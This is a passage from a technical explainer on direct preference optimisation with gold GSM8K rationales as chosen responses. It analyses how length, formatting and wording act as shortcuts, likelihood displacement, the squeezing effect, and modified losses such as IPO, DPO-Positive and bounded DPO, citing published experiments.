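When pairs are built from gold rationales and a small model's wrong answers, the gold rationale is always chosen and the model's answer is always rejected. GSM8K supplies one rationale per problem, so the same text appears on both sides only by coincidence. If the small model is sampled with min-p or top-p, any gold rationale that contains an excluded token has a probability of exactly zero, which makes $p/q$ infinite. Without truncation, the model would in principle give every text some probability, and $p/q$ would stay finite for the gold rationales.

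The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets a finite target. In place of the DPO loss, it uses

$$\left(\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2},$$

where $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the amounts by which the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses have risen above their values under the reference model. With $\beta=0.2$ the target for $\Delta_w-\Delta_l$ is 2.5, so on each pair the policy should make the chosen response about 12 times more likely relative to the rejected one, and no more. This keeps the margin from growing without limit. But the data still contains no wrong gold rationales and no correct answers from the small model, so a change in style can account for the whole 2.5.

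IPO also leaves the probability of responses outside the preference data uncontrolled. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a case with three possible responses in which the data compare only the first two. Minimising the IPO loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but leaves the probability of the third free, so the resulting policy can be arbitrarily far from the reference model.

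### Where training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes independent draws from $p$ and $q$, enough pairs to cover every possible response, a policy flexible enough to represent any distribution, and training that reaches the exact minimum. Real training does not meet these conditions, and Lahlou and colleagues' DPO model reached about 58 percent on GSM8K, far below the 99.8 percent in the example. The formula gives the direction and relative strength of the loss's pushes, but it does not predict the accuracy that training will reach.

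Coverage is probably the least realistic assumption. For a new problem, the formula assumes that the policy can compute $p/q$ for each possible answer, which includes identifying the right ones. In practice, the policy has to extrapolate from the training problems, and the loss doesn't determine which features it uses.

Filtering by final answer is easier to handle because it replaces $q$ with the distribution of the small model's responses that fail the check, and the rest of the derivation still applies. In the two-feature example, suppose the checker marks 5 percent of right answers as wrong. The odds that a rejected response is right fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 180, so the multiplier for correctness rises from 441 to 8,820, while the multiplier for style stays at 361. A good checker therefore makes correctness the stronger signal, although a policy that learns only style can still reduce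 the loss to 0.083.

Digit corruption violates the assumption of independent draws, because the rejected step is a copy of the chosen one with new digits. Its ideal scorer is different as a result. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are two steps that differ only in their digits. The procedure is as likely to turn $a$ into $b$ as $b$ into $a$, so the corruption probabilities cancel, and the chance that $a$ is the chosen step is

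$$\frac{p(a)}{p(a)+p(b)}.$$

The best score is now $\log p$ plus a constant that can differ for each wording as well as for each prompt. Because the pairs never compare one wording with another, the loss doesn't favor the gold writers' phrasing over the policy's own. Within a given sentence, it favors the numbers the gold writers would use, which are nearly always right.

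## Length, format and wording as shortcuts

In most of these pairs, a reader could tell the gold rationale from the model's answer without checking the arithmetic, because the gold rationale is terse and plain, while a small chat model tends to explain more and add formatting.

### What gives the author away

The table shows typical differences for Natalia's problem. The sums written in words and the gold closing sentence come from pairs that Lahlou and colleagues published. Most of the examples in the small model's column are invented.

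| Feature | Gold rationale | Small model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two or three short sentences | Restates the question and explains every step |
| Sums | "48/2 = 24" | "half as many clips in May, which is 24 clips" |
| Calculator marks | In the raw data, each sum again in double angle brackets | None |
| Answer line | Four hash marks and the number, or "The solution to the problem is 72" | "So Natalia sold 72 clips in total!" |
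| Layout | Plain text | Markdown, with bold headings and numbered lists |
| Opening | The first calculation | "Sure! Let's break this down." |
| Ending | Stops after the answer | Stops at a length limit, or runs on into a new question |

If the pairs weren't cleaned, the calculator marks and the gold answer line would identify the chosen response. Differences in phrasing are harder to remove. In the three printed pairs for Natalia's problem, two of the gold steps contain an equals sign and none of the Llama steps does. Randomising the digits in the Llama steps doesn't remove this difference.

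Cues in the rejected responses are probably stronger than those in the gold ones. After SFT, the policy already gives the gold closing sentence a high probability, so DPO has little room to raise it. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.9, its log-probability can rise by at most 0.105, which adds 0.02 to the margin at $\beta=0.2$. The log-probability of a token that appears only in rejected responses can fall without limit, as with the "Next step: " label, so "Sure!" is a better shortcut than the hash marks.

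Training software normally adds an end-of-text token to each response, which teaches the policy when to stop. If the software adds it to the gold rationales but not to drafts that hit the length limit, the token becomes a sign of the chosen response. If a draft runs on into a new question, most of its tokens may belong to that question, and DPO lowers their probability along with that of the original mistake.

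Differences like these seem to have made one benchmark, RewardBench, too easy. It tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. According to *AceMath* (2024), its mathematics examples pair a correct human-written solution with a wrong one from GPT-4, and the human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adds that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps. Reward models reached more than 95 percent accuracy on this test.

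Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, proposed a replacement called RewardMATH, in which GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution and models write nine wrong ones. Most reward models scored about 30 percent or less. Part of the drop comes from the larger number of candidates, because a reward model that won each of nine independent comparisons 95 percent of the time would win all nine only 63 percent of the time. The rest fits the suspicion that reward models had been using style to pick the correct solution.

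### Length in the margin

The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. Suppose training changes the log-probability of every token by the same amount $d$, on both sides of the pair. The reward of each response is then $\beta d$ times its length, and the margin is

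$$m=\beta\, d\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big).$$

The margin grows when every token becomes more likely if the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, and when every token becomes less likely if it is shorter.

Suppose a gold rationale has 60 tokens and a small model's draft has 160. If $\beta=0.2$ and the log-probability of every token changes by $d=-0.05$, each token becomes about 5 percent less likely and the margin is $0.2\times(-0.05)\times(-100)=1$. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, and it would fall by the same amount if the draft were right.

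A change like this lowers the probability of long responses most. At $d=-0.05$, the 60-token response becomes 20 times less likely and the 160-token response about 3,000 times less likely. Because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, the lost probability has to go elsewhere. Some may go to the end-of-text token, which would make the policy stop sooner. Using gold rationales as the chosen side may therefore push the policy towards shorter responses.

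Real training doesn't change every token equally. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length. It also presents a modified loss that shortened outputs by 10 to 40 percent while improving performance.

Single-step pairs are less prone to the length effect than pairs of whole solutions. Counting an equals sign as a word, the gold steps for Natalia's problem have 8, 11 and 7 words, and the Llama steps have 17, 6 and 13. The gold step is shorter in the first and third pairs but longer in the second, so a uniform shift toward shorter steps helps on two pairs and hurts on the other.

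Early work on DPO and length found the opposite problem, with models becoming too wordy. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences between chat replies and between summaries. The chosen chat replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, yet the DPO model's answers were about twice as long on average.

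The length formula doesn't explain an effect of that size. With $\beta=0.1$ and $d=0.1$, a gap of 3.9 tokens adds only 0.039 to the margin. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in reward on answers the DPO policy generated. A preference for length could therefore go unnoticed in the training pairs and still affect the model's answers.

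Answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty, the win rate kept rising for two epochs and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. They think plain DPO learned length first and then failed to learn subtler features. That would be an example of the gradient starvation described above, although GPT-4's bias toward long answers complicates the win-rate comparison.

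### Training for shorter reasoning

Shorter solutions are not necessarily worse. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled two responses per question from each of two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH, and always marked the shorter one as preferred, whether or not it was correct. After training, responses were roughly 30 to 60 percent shorter, while accuracy fluctuated without a large drop. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, but correct ones also became 10 to 25 percent shorter. The models learned brevity from the pairs themselves, since the formula above doesn't apply to the training method, SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them.

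Length also partly predicts correctness. Before this training, one of the models averaged about 2,500 tokens on MATH when it was right and 6,100 when it was wrong. Part of the gap arises because harder questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, but accuracy also fell on a fixed question once the reasoning became very long. A policy that learned only to favor shorter answers from such responses would therefore sometimes favor the correct one without having learned what makes it correct.

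*Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that training for brevity cut output on the Minerva-Math benchmark by 64 percent and slightly raised accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly on a few other benchmarks.

*SKIP* (2026) is less reassuring. Its method shortens the reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH, using points in a solution where the model has given a wrong answer earlier and gives a right one later. Dropping the requirement for an earlier wrong answer usually shortened the trained model's answers further, but accuracy fell significantly. The paper suggests that the extra pairs included questions too simple to need much thought, which taught the model "lazy thinking habits". Many GSM8K questions are easy for a current model.

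The effect of shortening also depends on the starting length. A reasoning model that writes 3,000 tokens on a school problem can lose half of them and keep every necessary calculation, but a policy that solves Natalia's problem in two lines can't lose half of its answer without dropping a calculation it needs. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, a model that gave answers without working solved about a quarter as many problems as one that showed its steps.

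Pairing responses from different sources can work well when the chosen response is the longer one. *Thinking Preference Optimization* (2025) used long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 as the chosen responses and short answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model as the rejected ones. After training, both length and accuracy rose on most tests. The experiment can't separate the benefit of writing more from that of R1's better reasoning. The length difference in these pairs favoured showing more working, whereas terse gold rationales favour showing less.

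### Three bold sections over two

How far can DPO push a surface feature? Geng and colleagues tested this with the number of sections under bold headings in a response. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs that differed in this number and then counted sections in its answers to new prompts:

| Training | Sections in the training responses | Sections in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.9 |
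| SFT | 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 2 rejected | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 chosen, 3 rejected | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 3 rejected | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three sections reduced the number of sections the model wrote, because it already wrote more than three. DPO on pairs that preferred three sections over two raised the number to 81, with nearly every word becoming a heading, even though no training response had more than three sections. The model had learned the direction of the difference and extrapolated far beyond both responses in the pair. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of sections left the count almost unchanged, so DPO training alone didn't cause the increase.

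The reversed pairs are closer to the gold-rationale case, where the preferred response is plain text and the rejected one is Markdown. After training on the reversed pairs, the model wrote fewer sections than either response in a pair. Losing headings would not harm a mathematics model, but if it also cut its reasoning steps in this way, it could start skipping steps that it needs.

This result came from a single model, and the feature differed in the same direction in every pair. Gold rationales aren't shorter or plainer in every pair, so a less extreme result is likely. Still, a difference of one section was enough, so it is hard to dismiss any consistent difference as too small to matter.

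### Mixed sources in safety training

Chat data provide the fullest test of pairs with different authors. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model first had SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. DPO then used the same 10,000 safety-related prompts throughout, with pairs from several sources:

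- **Human over own:** the response that people chose in an existing dataset, over the policy's own response.
- **Stronger over own:** a response from GPT-4o or a larger open model, over the policy's own.
- **Ranked pool:** the best and worst responses from a group of models, according to a reward model.
- **Ranked own:** the best and worst of the policy's own responses, again according to a reward model.
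- **Original pairs:** the dataset's pairs with their human labels.

The test consisted of 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 5 counted as unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe replies, with the results for the largest pool of eleven models:

| Policy | Human over own | GPT-4o over own | Ranked pool | Original pairs | Ranked own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
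| Llama-2-7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Every model was safest after training on its own ranked responses. Pairs with a chosen response from another model and a rejected response from the policy gave the worst results. Using larger open models for the chosen responses worked about as badly as using GPT-4o. Results were similar with prompts from a second safety dataset.

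Training on the mixed pairs had looked very successful because, with GPT-4o on the chosen side, the loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps and stayed there. The loss on the policy's own ranked pairs came down slowly. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses. It scored almost all chosen responses in the GPT-4o pairs near 1 and almost all rejected ones near 0, while the scores for the policy's own pairs overlapped. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Where separation was very hard, the difference in safety between the two responses may have been too small to learn from.

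Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial cues instead of safety. That is plausible, but label errors could also have contributed. In the direct pairings, nobody checked that the policy's own response was the less safe one. After safety training, that response may often have been a refusal, and DPO would then have made refusals less likely.

The "human over own" and "original pairs" columns have the same chosen responses, so human text on the chosen side can't be the whole problem. Replacing the rejected responses with the policy's own raised Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe share from 0.27 to 0.64, but this change removed the human comparison as well as adding a second author. When a reward model ranked both sides, the gap was much smaller. The unsafe share was 0.30 with several authors and 0.16 with one for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.30 and 0.27 for Qwen2-7B. Mixing authors probably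 does some harm, but perhaps not most of the harm in the first two columns.

Attempts to find the cue failed. The policy's own responses to the safety prompts were longer than the human-chosen ones, the same direction as a chatty draft beside a terse gold rationale. Starting from an unsafe share of 0.51, Wang and colleagues tried three changes to the human-over-own pairs:

| Change | Unsafe share |
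|---|---|
| Equal average length on both sides | 0.49 |
| No stray speaker labels, list symbols and similar marks | 0.60 |
| Only pairs with equal scores for relevance to the prompt | 0.53 |

With 100 test prompts, the sampling error on each figure is about 5 points, so none of these clearly differs from 0.51. Each change removed one cue and left the others. As long as a response's author still determined its label, the policy could rely on another difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The failures therefore don't rule out length or format as shortcuts when they occur together with other cues.

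The damage also didn't extend to general ability, at least on average. In a separate set of runs with general chat prompts, each model's average over five benchmarks varied by no more than about 0.02 between pairing methods. Scores on individual benchmarks sometimes varied more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 0.47 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on the original pairs, but 0.37 after training on pairs that preferred GPT-4o's responses to its own. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, was higher with the GPT-4o pairs (0.50 compared with 0.39), which roughly offset the drop. None of the five benchmarks asks for a worked solution to an arithmetic problem, so they are weak evidence about performance on GSM8K.

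The rejected responses here came from the policy, so learning to avoid their style means changing how the policy normally writes. In the small-model recipe, neither the chosen nor the rejected responses come from the policy. Learning to avoid the small model's style may change the policy less, if it seldom wrote that way.

### Right answers in other words

The policy may have learned thousands of small preferences for one word over another rather than a single cue. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which adds a scoring layer on top of the language model's internal representation of the response. Both can use the same language model, pairs and loss, but the implicit one depended more heavily on the particular tokens in a response.

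For example, suppose the policy is about to generate Natalia's total and assigns probability 0.5 to "=", 0.4 to "is" and 0.1 to everything else. The gold rationale continues "= 72" and the small model's answer continues "is 62". If an update raises the logit of "=" by 1 and lowers that of "is" by 1, their probabilities become 0.85 and 0.09. At $\beta=0.2$, any continuation that starts with "=" gains 0.11 in implicit reward, and any that starts with "is" loses 0.29. Unless training also changes the digits' probabilities enough to outweigh this, the false "= 62" now has a higher reward than the true "is 72".

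Razin and colleagues derive the general version assuming the model's internal representations stay fixed. Training on a chosen response raises the reward of another response where the two have the same tokens in similar contexts, but can lower it where the other response has a different token that would have fitted just as well. An explicit reward model has this problem to a lesser degree because its score depends on the representation of the whole response, and paraphrases may have similar representations.

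They tested this by asking models whether they agreed with various statements. Four handwritten replies that expressed agreement were always chosen over four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these replies perfectly. On paraphrases of the same replies, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the implicit models almost always preferred disagreement when the wording was new. This is an extreme case, because gold rationales vary far more than eight fixed replies.

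Experiments with ordinary datasets gave milder results, apart from one. The figures are average ranking accuracies for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
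| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |

The last row resembles the gold-rationale problem. Both mathematics benchmarks draw on the same set of 500 problems, but the correct solutions in RewardMATH are GPT-4 rewrites and those in RewardBench are human-written. The implicit reward separated right from wrong almost perfectly on RewardMATH, where models wrote both solutions, but did little better than guessing on RewardBench, where people wrote the right one. A policy trained on gold rationales faces the reverse change, because it learns from human-written solutions and then has to favour right answers in its own usual wording.

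Implicit rewards did better than explicit ones when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, but Razin and colleagues do not establish why. Their tests measure ranking, and a policy that ranks solutions badly can still write good ones.

In another experiment, however, Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The chosen and rejected responses were both lists of points, so wording did little to distinguish them. The implicit reward ranked 99.3 percent of new pairs correctly, which suggests that training with this loss can teach a model a real property when the chosen and rejected responses look alike, although the model never produced a valid route itself.

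## How training changes the probability of each side

In an invented example, the policy after SFT gives the 60-token gold rationale for Natalia's problem a log-probability of −20. It gives −90 to a 160-token draft from the small model, which opens with "Sure!" and ends with 62 clips. The margin starts at zero, so the pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Some updates later, the draft has fallen to −121.5 and the gold rationale to −22. With $\beta=0.2$, the margin is now 0.2 × (31.5 − 2) = 5.9, close to the margin that style alone produces in the two-feature example above. The loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.003, and the weight from 0.5 to 0.003.

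These changes did not require the policy to learn the right total. The draft's log-probability could have fallen by the full 31.5 because its chatty phrases became less likely, while 62 remained as likely as before. The gold rationale has also become about seven times less likely.

### What a solved pair can still teach

If each update widens the margin in proportion to the weight, going from 5.9 to 6.9 takes about 230 times as many updates as going from 0 to 1. The real slowdown is smaller, because AdamW, a common optimiser, rescales its steps when gradients shrink. But it rescales the combined gradient, so a pair with a weight of 0.003 still contributes little to the update compared with one with a weight of 0.5.

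In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on the gold solutions of GSM8K and MATH and sampled 100 solutions per problem. They then trained a fresh copy of each model on the correct samples and used DPO to make it prefer correct samples to incorrect ones. In the training curves for DeepSeek-Math, the chosen response soon had the higher implicit reward in nearly every pair, on both datasets. By their account, the original DPO work saw this in only 60 to 70 percent of pairs.

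They suggest two causes. The chosen responses came from a model closer to the policy than the one that wrote the rejected responses, and there were few enough questions for the policy to memorize the preferences. The first cause only partly fits their description of the data. In the whole-solution pairs, the same model sampled both sides, although the policy had already trained on the correct solutions. Different models generated the two sides only in a second dataset, which rejected a single wrong step and took most of its chosen continuations from the newer model. The curves reached 1 for both datasets.

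Hwang and colleagues also removed the concluding answer and the end-of-text token from only the rejected responses, because penalising "The answer is Y" had led the model to contradict its own reasoning in the last line. A policy that already ends its solutions properly can't gain much margin from this difference, so it probably explains only a little of the curve.

A win rate near 1 was a poor predictor of accuracy. DPO on whole solutions raised DeepSeek-Math's accuracy on MATH from 34.82 to 34.92 percent, while DPO on the single-step pairs raised it to 37.68 percent.

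### Why the gold rationale can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

One update can lower both sides because words share features. Take a policy that answers in one word, and let a single number describe each word: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The policy computes a number $h$ from the prompt, and each word's logit is $h$ times its number, plus a constant. A pair prefers "No" to "Never". The difference between their logits is $-h-(-2h)=h$, plus a constant, so training has to raise $h$. But a higher $h$ also favours "Yes". If $h$ rises by 2, the probabilities change like this:

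| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.76 |

"No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the loss has fallen, but the policy has switched to the opposite answer.

Real models represent words with thousands of numbers, which training can also adjust, but Razin and colleagues saw the same effect in them. They trained OLMo-1B with DPO on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". In the largest drop, averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while tokens meaning "yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and other tokens, including "No" and "Never", became more likely.

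Displacement is harmless if the gold rationale's probability moves to something equally good, and it may even be an improvement if the probability moves to a correct solution in the policy's own wording. The policy gets worse if the probability moves to a wrong answer such as "62 clips", but the margin looks the same in both cases.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts how far the chosen side will fall. A language model computes an internal vector at each position in a text. Write $S_w$ for the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $S_l$ for the sum over the rejected one. The score is

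$$\text{CHES}=S_w\cdot S_l-S_w\cdot S_w,$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall. They tested it by training three models on sets of 512 chat pairs with different scores. The ranking by score matched the ranking by change in log-probability exactly. Edit distance between the two texts, an earlier candidate, did not predict the fall.

The lengths of the two sides also affect the score. For Llama-3-8B on one chat dataset, over 99 percent of the products between these vectors were positive. If every product equals the same positive number $c$, a 60-token gold rationale paired with a 160-token draft scores $c(60\times160-60^2)=6{,}000c$, and swapping the lengths gives $-16{,}000c$. The probability of the gold side therefore tends to fall when a short gold rationale is paired with a long draft.

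Pairs made by corrupting digits leave no stylistic cue, but they may still be prone to displacement. Their two sides have equal length and almost identical vectors, so their score is near zero, which is higher than the score for two dissimilar texts of the same length.

One result suggests that off-policy pairs can avoid displacement. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70 percent of pairs both responses were refusals, and DPO cut the refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. When they used responses from other models, labelled by human raters, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate didn't drop. A gold rationale and a wrong answer also differ clearly, so displacement is possible but not certain with this recipe, and is worth measuring.

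### Pushing down text that is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study a related problem that depends on how likely the rejected text was initially. An update that lowers one token's log-probability also raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most probable of those other tokens gains the most. They call this the squeezing effect.

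The table shows one large update (a step of 5, with all logits free to move) in two invented cases. The rejected token is junk that is very unlikely under the policy in the first case, and the policy's most probable token in the second.

| Token | Rejecting junk | Rejecting the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's favourite | 70% → 97% | 70% → 19% |
| The gold writers' token | 20% → 2% | 20% → 68% |
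| Ten other tokens together | 9.9% → 0.4% | 10% → 13% |
| Junk token | 0.1% → almost 0 | – |

Rejecting the policy's most likely token has the intended effect, but rejecting a junk token makes the most likely token even more likely, whether or not it is correct. The gold token also loses most of its probability.

DPO also pushes the gold token up. If both tokens follow the same text, this cancels the side effects, so only the two tokens' own logits change. After the responses diverge, the side effects no longer cancel, because the policy is predicting from different texts. A gold rationale and a chatty draft often diverge at the first word, while a digit-corrupted step matches the original until the first changed digit.

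In Ren and Sutherland's experiments with chat data, the probability of nearly every response they tracked fell during DPO, including rephrasings of the chosen ones. The exception was the text formed by taking the policy's most probable token at each position of the chosen response. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes, faster than the chosen responses did during SFT (from −130 to −90). They think this may explain why models sometimes repeat themselves after DPO. The fall was worse after longer SFT, which is a reason to be wary of PORT's three SFT passes.

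The small-model recipe is vulnerable to this effect because its rejected responses are off-policy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that on-policy rejected responses weaken the effect because they lie where the model is confident. High temperatures make the effect worse because each junk token they add is a case like the one in the first column of the table. The gold text can also be improbable, particularly if SFT was short, and its tokens then lose probability too.

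*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, finds that the weight on solved pairs often doesn't shrink enough to limit the damage. With easy rejected responses, the loss is already small, but the gradient from the rejected side stays large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to rejected-side errors that grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most, and proposes a different optimiser to counter it.

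Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer improbable. They justify this partly by noting that both responses in a chat pair are often reasonable. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's 47 percent of the time before DPO and 69 percent after four passes. With Claude 3 as the judge, the figure rose from 47 to 60 percent. The justification doesn't apply to a small model's wrong answers, and SFT on them would teach the policy the errors and phrases that DPO must then remove.

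### More room on the rejected side

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the rejected response dominates the loss. If the policy's probability for it goes to zero, the loss also goes to zero, for any nonzero probability of the chosen response. Raising the chosen response's probability can't bring the loss to zero on its own, because a probability can't exceed 1. In the running example, raising the gold rationale's log-probability from −20 to 0 would add only 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the margin.

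Cho and colleagues also point out that the slope of the loss with respect to each probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the slope is four times as steep on the rejected side, and the gap widens as the rejected response becomes rarer. The steeper slope doesn't guarantee that the rejected probability will change faster, since training changes the model's parameters and DPO gives the two *log*-probabilities equal weight. But when they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over a small chat dataset, the rejected probability did fall faster, as predicted. The chosen probability also fell, so other responses must have become more likely.

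*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the chosen and rejected parts of the DPO gradient. It finds that the chosen part drives most of the early learning, while the rejected part later helps on data unlike the training set. Dropping the rejected part might lose some of DPO's advantage over SFT.

### Losses that hold the gold rationale up

Four modified losses change the balance between the two sides. In the table, $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, $p_w$ and $p_l$ their probabilities under the policy, and $n_w$ and $n_l$ their lengths in tokens. The last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes the gold log-probability up and the draft log-probability down at the point the running example reached, where gold has fallen by 2 and the draft by 31.5.

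| Loss | Formula for one pair | Pull on gold | Pull on draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, $\alpha=1$ | $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)-\alpha\,\frac{\log p_w}{n_w}$ | 0.017 | 0.0005 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | $-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-\lambda\max(0,-r_w)\big)$ | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Bounded DPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | $-\log\sigma(r_w-\tilde r_l)$ | 0.11 | almost 0 |
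| REDI, $\alpha=0.8$ | $-\frac{\log p_w}{n_w}+\alpha\,\frac{\log p_l}{n_l}$ | 0.017 | 0.005 |

Learning rates differ between methods, so the balance within a row means more than the size of the numbers.

An added likelihood term applies SFT to the chosen response during DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rationale, that DPO may train a model to distinguish good reasoning from bad without training it to produce good reasoning. The strongest evidence comes from Pang and colleagues, whose model started at 55.6 percent on GSM8K and, after one round on the same pairs, reached 73.1 percent with the term and 61.8 percent without it. Running SFT on the chosen responses before plain DPO gave only 60.3 percent. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell under plain DPO and rose with the term.

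Cho and colleagues object that the term outweighs DPO by a factor of at least 10 at common settings, which is true if the term isn't divided by response length. Pang and colleagues divide it by length, and with their $\beta$ of 0.1, its gradient on a 60-token response is about a third of DPO's at the start of training. The term's gradient becomes the larger of the two later, because DPO's weight shrinks while the term's stays the same.

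The gain may not carry over to gold rationales. Pang and colleagues' chosen side included both the model's own correct solutions and the gold one, so the term reinforced correct answers in the model's own words. When they ran SFT on gold solutions alone, the model's own correct solutions barely became more likely. If the chosen side has only gold rationales, the term only continues the earlier SFT, and in PORT more SFT hardly changed GSM8K accuracy.

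Other results are mixed. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that the term lowered performance in repeated rounds of DPO on mathematics. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further.

**DPO-Positive**, a loss Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. In the running example, the gold rationale's implicit reward is −0.4, so with $\lambda=5$ (an illustrative value) the penalty is 2 and the margin drops from 5.9 to 3.9. The weight on the pair rises about sevenfold, and the pull on the gold rationale is six times the pull on the draft. Once the gold rationale is back at its starting probability, the penalty disappears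 and the loss becomes ordinary DPO. In Cho and colleagues' small simulation, the chosen response for one prompt therefore ended at almost exactly its starting probability, while the rejected response's probability kept falling.

**Bounded DPO.** Cho and colleagues' own method replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

$$\tilde r_l=\beta\log\frac{\lambda\,p_l+(1-\lambda)\,p_l^{\text{ref}}}{p_l^{\text{ref}}}.$$

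Even if $p_l$ falls to zero, $\tilde r_l$ can't go below $\beta\log(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, the rejected side can add at most 0.14 to the margin, however many chatty phrases the policy learns to avoid. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the margin stays at zero or more, so this limit also means the gold rationale can lose at most half its probability. The sevenfold fall in the running example would give a loss of 0.83, which is above its starting value.

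In this recipe, the protection from bounded DPO also reduces how much the model learns from the small model's errors. Once a draft's log-probability has fallen by 5 (0.03 per token over 160 tokens), its gradient weight is less than 1 percent of the gold rationale's. From then on, bounded DPO is close to weighted SFT on gold rationales, and the errors contribute almost nothing.

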